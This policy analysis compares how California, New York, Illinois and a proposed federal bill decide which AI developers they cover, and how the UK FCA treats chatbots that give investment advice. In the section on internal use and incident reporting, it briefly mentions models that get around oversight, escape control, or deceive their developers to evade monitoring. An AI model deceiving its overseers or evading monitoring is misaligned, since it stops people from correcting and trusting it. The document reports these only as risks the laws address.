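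California thus has an adviser on the boundary, as the UK does in the FCA, but no one with the Treasury's power to move it by order. Only new legislation can change the figures. The law firm Orrick points out in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that cheaper computing and continued investment could bring more developers above the compute threshold, which is one reason for the yearly review. The department may recommend replacing compute or revenue with measures of capability. It must also consider whether developers could tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders could check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the Act, still lists the choice of companies to cover among the main decisions facing California.

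### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first measured a developer's size by its spending. A State Senate draft covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, and exempted accredited colleges. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that this version is closer to California's law. It has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

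The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

New York also requires registration. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles the UK's general prohibition on unauthorised financial business, though the comparison does not appear in either law. But a British bank has to satisfy a regulator before it opens, while New York's statement mainly identifies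 the company, its owners and its contacts, and the section includes no test of whether the company's models are safe.

New York gave the job to its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, whose new AI office opened registration on 10 November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Jones Walker, a law firm, notes that the department is known for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. The choice may also make it easier for states to work together. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

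Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would add a spending test. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same 10^26 threshold for frontier developers and two higher tiers:

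- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months.
- A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period.

Both figures include affiliates. All spending on AI development, training, security and evaluation also counts, however the company records it, which makes the test harder to avoid through bookkeeping.

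All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, usually within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and register with the Department of Commerce. A very large developer would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate and report at least every six months.

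According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations of the same kind on developers, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the relevant statutes.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The bill directs this official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency and to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Those instructions may conflict with the rule against lowering thresholds. If better algorithms make a dangerous model possible with 10^25 FLOP, covering its developer would require a lower compute threshold, which the official could not set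 without Congress.

### Three invented developers

The following table applies SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act to three imaginary companies. The spending figures and the start-up's revenue are totals for the past three years.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Giant: model above 10^26 FLOP, $30 billion revenue last year, $40 billion AI spending | Large frontier developer: framework, risk summaries, fines | Very large: framework, audit, registration and licensed verifier |
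| Start-up: model above 10^26 FLOP, $60 million revenue, $1.5 billion AI spending | Frontier developer: short transparency report and incident reports, no civil penalty | Large: framework, audit and registration |
| Rich firm: largest model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, $100 billion revenue last year, $5 billion AI spending | Outside | Outside |

The federal bill is much stricter on the start-up, because the bill's revenue test is low and the start-up's spending is high. The rich firm is outside both the bill and SB 53, although its model was trained with five times the compute of the EU threshold. If the firm used slightly more than twice as much compute for its next model, it would go from having no duties under SB 53 to having all of them.

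A company that spent $20 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would be in the lowest tier of both regimes, since neither classes a developer as large without revenue. A well-funded laboratory that was holding back its models might be in this position. The $1 billion spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would cover such a company.

### What happens near a threshold

A developer with $499 million in revenue must publish a few facts about its model, while one with $501 million needs a safety framework and can be fined. But few companies would turn down sales to avoid writing a safety framework. Developers can more easily stay below a compute threshold on purpose, by stopping a training run early or making training more efficient.

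SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a start-up whose sales jump to $2 billion in 2026 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2027. The FRONTIER Act would use the total for the past 36 months, updated every month, so a fast-growing company would move up sooner and a shrinking one would stay in its tier for longer.

Counting affiliates prevents a company from avoiding the law by splitting itself up, but only where there is common control. If a large technology company owns a minority stake in a start-up and does not control it, the large company's revenue does not count. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this might leave out a subsidiary that a company owns directly, which looks like a drafting mistake.

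Another gap concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The early New York draft defined it, but SB 53 does not mention it. A distilled model would therefore probably count as a frontier model in California only if its own training used more than 10^26 FLOP, however much of the larger model's ability it acquired.

### Training, internal use and release

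A developer could also keep its most powerful model for its own staff. SB 53 would still cover the developer, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training. But the transparency report is due only when the developer makes the model available to others for purposes other than developing or evaluating it, so the public might learn nothing specific about an internal model.

The state would learn more about a large developer. A large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and internal use, including the possibility that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers do not have to send these summaries. The summaries are confidential, though an earlier version of the bill would have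 made the assessments public, according to the Assembly committee.

Incident reporting also covers internal models, but California defines incidents narrowly. Developers must report theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if it leads to death or injury. They must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury requirement for theft and loss of control. Its verifiers would assess internal use, and its emergency orders could restrict that use. A very large developer would therefore gain much less by keeping a model off the market.

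### The cost of being inside

Banks need permission to operate and must hold capital, but a developer in California can train and release a frontier model without anyone's approval. The Act also sets no safety standard for the model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, legislators left out SB 1047's requirements for a full shutdown capability and for safety measures before training. The California legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

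The main new burden on those developers is that the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that can be fined, and a much smaller share for the leading ones. Since the developer writes the framework, it can reduce this risk by promising less. A developer would lose much more by giving up a more capable model to stay below 10^26 FLOP.

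Goodhart's argument therefore implies little movement across California's boundary, because the rules barely lower the return on being inside it. The FRONTIER Act would give companies a stronger incentive to stay outside its boundary. A company that broke its transparency or verification rules could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million over a year, and the maximum for violating an emergency order would be ten times as high. The top tier would also give outside assessors access to a company's records, staff and systems. But to avoid that tier, a company would have to keep its AI spending below $10 billion over three years or its revenue below $5 billion, and either would be a large sacrifice for a company competing at the frontier.

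There is less evidence of actual avoidance. Ball and Ramakrishnan predict that companies may try to keep models just below compute thresholds, but they name no company that has done so. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. In California, developers do not have to disclose how much compute they used in their transparency reports, and developers below the threshold do not have to report at all.

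## 2026: the UK financial regulator considers general-purpose chatbots

The AI laws in the EU and the American states cover a developer based on the size of its model or business, but UK financial regulation could cover the same developer because its chatbot tells someone which investment to buy. The FCA took a position on this in its March 2026 perimeter report, the first edition with an entry on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

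According to the FCA, people who ask these tools for help with money are not receiving regulated advice. They therefore cannot take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. They also cannot claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers when an authorised firm fails. But a model deployed specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter". The FCA did not list chatbots among the areas where it wants the perimeter changed.

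If a start-up builds a retirement-planning app on a general-purpose model, the FCA's view is that the start-up probably needs authorisation. Someone who asks the model's ordinary chatbot the same question and gets the same answer has none of the protection that the app's users would have under an authorised firm.

### One conversation, test by test

A hypothetical 34-year-old user has £20,000 in savings, hopes to buy a house in ten years, and asks a chatbot which fund to buy. The chatbot names one company's fund and explains why it suits a ten-year goal. Chapter 8 of the FCA's perimeter manual (PERG 8) gives guidance on investment advice, arranging and financial promotions. The analysis below applies the general tests to this example and is not an FCA ruling.

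The requirement for a specified investment is the easiest to meet, because units in a fund are on the Treasury's list. The advice must also concern a particular investment. If the chatbot had only suggested "a cheap global index fund", it would have given generic advice, which is unregulated. Recommending a named savings account would also fall outside the regulated activity of advising on investments, which does not cover ordinary deposits.

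An opinion on whether the user should buy a fund is advice, but facts about the fund's charges are not. The answer looks like a personal recommendation, since it names a fund and presents it as suitable for this user's circumstances. The legal threshold is lower for an unauthorised company. Since 2018, most authorised firms have needed permission to advise only if they make personal recommendations. For everyone else, the older definition still applies, and it covers any advice on the merits of buying a particular investment. The provider could therefore meet this test even if the user had disclosed nothing personal.

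The business test is harder to apply. For investment advice, the Treasury has set a narrow version that requires a person to carry on "the business of engaging in" such activities. The FCA interprets this in its guidance to mean that the regulated activity must be a business in its own right. A chatbot provider can argue that it sells a general tool and that investment questions are incidental to it. The counterargument is that the chatbot answers such questions every day, often for paying subscribers.

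The provider might also try to use an exclusion that was written without chatbots in mind. One covers regularly updated information services whose principal purpose is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to buy investments. Another covers some advice that overseas firms give to customers who approached them.

Under a separate restriction on financial promotion, an unauthorised company may not, in the course of business, communicate an invitation or inducement to invest unless an authorised firm has approved it or an exemption applies. Almost any commercial interest satisfies the business test, so the main question is whether the chatbot's answer is an inducement. Under the FCA's guidance, an inducement has an element of persuasion, and the case that the answer is an inducement is weak if the provider gains nothing from the purchase. If the chatbot only names the fund and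 leaves the user to find a broker, this is also unlikely to count as arranging.

Now suppose an investment platform pays the provider £30 whenever a user follows the chatbot's link and buys. The chatbot's answer could be identical, but the provider now earns money from investment transactions, so it is harder to call the advice incidental. The provider also has a reason to persuade users to buy, which makes the answer look more like an inducement. A standing agreement to send buyers to the platform could count as arranging, especially if the chatbot also filled in the application. For insurance, the fee alone could be enough to meet the business test.

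The FCA's general statement is therefore easiest to defend when a chatbot gives generic answers and its provider earns nothing from what users buy, and much harder to defend when the chatbot recommends a named fund and the provider earns a referral fee.

### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), came out on 6 July and is known as the Mills Review. He finds that the activity-based perimeter remains "broadly sound", because a firm that gives advice or arranges transactions faces the same tests whatever technology it uses.

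He also finds three sources of pressure. General-purpose tools may influence people's decisions without clearly carrying on a regulated activity, which leaves them unprotected if something goes wrong. Regulated firms may have to compete with platforms that have similar influence but fewer duties. As chatbots add subscription tiers, referral deals and paid placement, business that closely resembles regulated business may become established outside the perimeter before regulators respond.

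The pressure depends on how much the user delegates. Mills uses a five-step "autonomy spectrum", with each step named after the role left to the human.

| Human's role | What the AI does, for example | State of the perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Explains account features | Works effectively |
| Collaborator | Compares savings products with the user | More complex, as influence emerges outside it |
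| Consultant | Builds a switching plan and asks for preferences | Pressure emerging, as recommendations resemble regulated activity |
| Approver | Prepares a transfer for the user to approve | Under pressure, as equivalent services may lack oversight |
| Observer | Carries out actions within agreed limits | Possible mismatch, as it may miss the firms with most influence |

The conversation about the fund is at the consultant step, so the pressure has already begun. Mills expects the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for what their firms do, to come under similar pressure only at the observer step. He does not predict that every service will reach that step.

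### What consumers think

Yonder Consulting conducted an online survey for the Review between 21 and 29 April 2026, covering 5,026 people with a current or savings account. The survey had quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing tenure and internet ability. About 26 percent agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, while 36 percent disagreed. Among people who already used AI for financial services, 57 percent agreed.

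Use was still limited. Of those who did any budgeting, saving, investing or similar task, 16 percent used AI to help. Among all respondents, 36 percent said they would use a tool that only assists them, 30 percent one that acts with their permission, and 20 percent one that acts alone within preset goals. These last three figures are a weaker guide to behaviour because most people have never tried such products.

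When Yonder asked respondents what would happen if advice from a general-purpose tool went wrong, only 40 percent correctly answered that there is no formal route to recourse. The other 60 percent either gave a wrong answer or said they did not know.

Young investors appear to rely on AI much more. In July the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and that 44 percent of younger respondents wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated.

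### A review and wider powers

Mills recommends that the FCA conduct a review within three to six months, so by early January 2027, of the use of general-purpose models outside the perimeter. The review would cover savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Lawyers on the review would examine how the business test applies to general-purpose tools, and how the promotion and arranging rules apply when one conversation runs from a first question to a purchase. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave both unchanged.

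He also proposes that the FCA intervene in stages. It would monitor how much people rely on chatbots, talk to providers about new business models, and prepare measures short of full authorisation. It would escalate if it found evidence of consumer harm, market distortion or regulatory arbitrage.

In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to seek wider powers under three existing regimes. Under the designated activities regime, the Treasury can name an activity and the FCA can set rules for anyone who does it, without requiring them to be authorised. The Treasury might, for example, designate the recommendation of named investments by a general-purpose chatbot. The FCA could then require warnings or record-keeping without regulating the rest of the developer's business. Mills would give the FCA direct powers under this regime, which could move part of the decision about the perimeter from ministers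 to the regulator.

Under the critical third parties regime, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority oversee the services that designated, systemically important suppliers provide to financial firms. A developer whose model runs inside many banks could qualify. But the regime does not cover the 34-year-old saver's conversation, because no financial firm stands between the saver and the developer. Mills suggests extending the FCA's powers beyond systemic issues. How much that would help the saver depends on whether the extended powers would still cover only services to financial firms.

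The third regime comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces. The CMA can set conduct requirements for the most powerful digital companies and fine businesses that break consumer law. If the FCA had direct powers under this Act, it could act against, for example, a chatbot provider that hid paid placements in its recommendations, even if those recommendations were not regulated advice.

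### The FCA's response

In April, the FCA and the Treasury agreed to work together on how AI affects the perimeter (HM Treasury). In September, members of the House of Lords pressed the FCA on whether to bring platforms such as ChatGPT inside the perimeter (Hughes, 2026, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*). A week later, the FCA was still only considering a review of it (Hughes, 2026, *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution*).

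On 19 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator was incorporating six of the seven Mills recommendations into its current work. It is unclear whether the perimeter review is among the six or has begun. Professional Adviser's *FCA: Boundary between regulated and unregulated AI financial advice becoming blurred* (2026) quotes her as saying the answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear.

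Rusu asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers, but EconoTimes notes that the FCA set no deadline. Disclaimers could correct some of the misunderstanding that the surveys found, but a user who lost money would still have no ombudsman to complain to.

Three days later another FCA official, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). That leaves guidance and persuasion as its main tools for now. On 24 November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms, as well as financial firms, that plan to offer AI agents in financial services.

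### Whether to bring chatbots inside

Regulated firms told Mills that the rules are unequal. Since April 2026, these firms have been able to offer "targeted support", suggestions designed for groups of customers with common characteristics. A chatbot can tailor its answer to one person's age, savings and bank statements without the same obligations. Mills calls this regulatory arbitrage, but had not seen technology firms trying to make financial services a core business. So far, this seems to have happened more because customers brought financial questions to a general tool than because developers designed it to avoid financial rules.

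In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Gareth Fatchett argues that existing law may already cover some of these conversations. He describes asking several widely available models for specific financial advice, and thinks the FCA's view that users are not receiving regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny". The fund example partly supports him, because whether a response counts as advice depends on what the chatbot tells the user, not on what else the tool can do. The business test is the main obstacle to his argument. If he is right about even some conversations, the FCA could act without new legislation, and the providers could already be breaking the general prohibition.

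The case for leaving general-purpose chatbots outside the perimeter starts with the fact that only about 9 percent of consumers receive traditional regulated advice. Mills puts the money in low-interest accounts at £300 billion. If providers needed authorisation, some might program their chatbots to refuse financial questions. Many users would then have no personal help, which may be worse than a fallible answer about savings rates or fund charges.

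That argument is weaker for large or irreversible decisions, such as moving a pension. Consumer groups told Mills that some people had already made poor decisions because of inaccurate or incomplete AI answers. Consumer law may sometimes offer redress, but he cites a 2025 Law Commission paper that found how well it works could depend on the context.

Mills also suggests that the FCA could reconsider targeted support if AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors, so that regulated firms can use it to give more individual help. Loosening the rules inside the perimeter in this way would narrow the gap that firms complain about, and their customers would keep access to the ombudsman.
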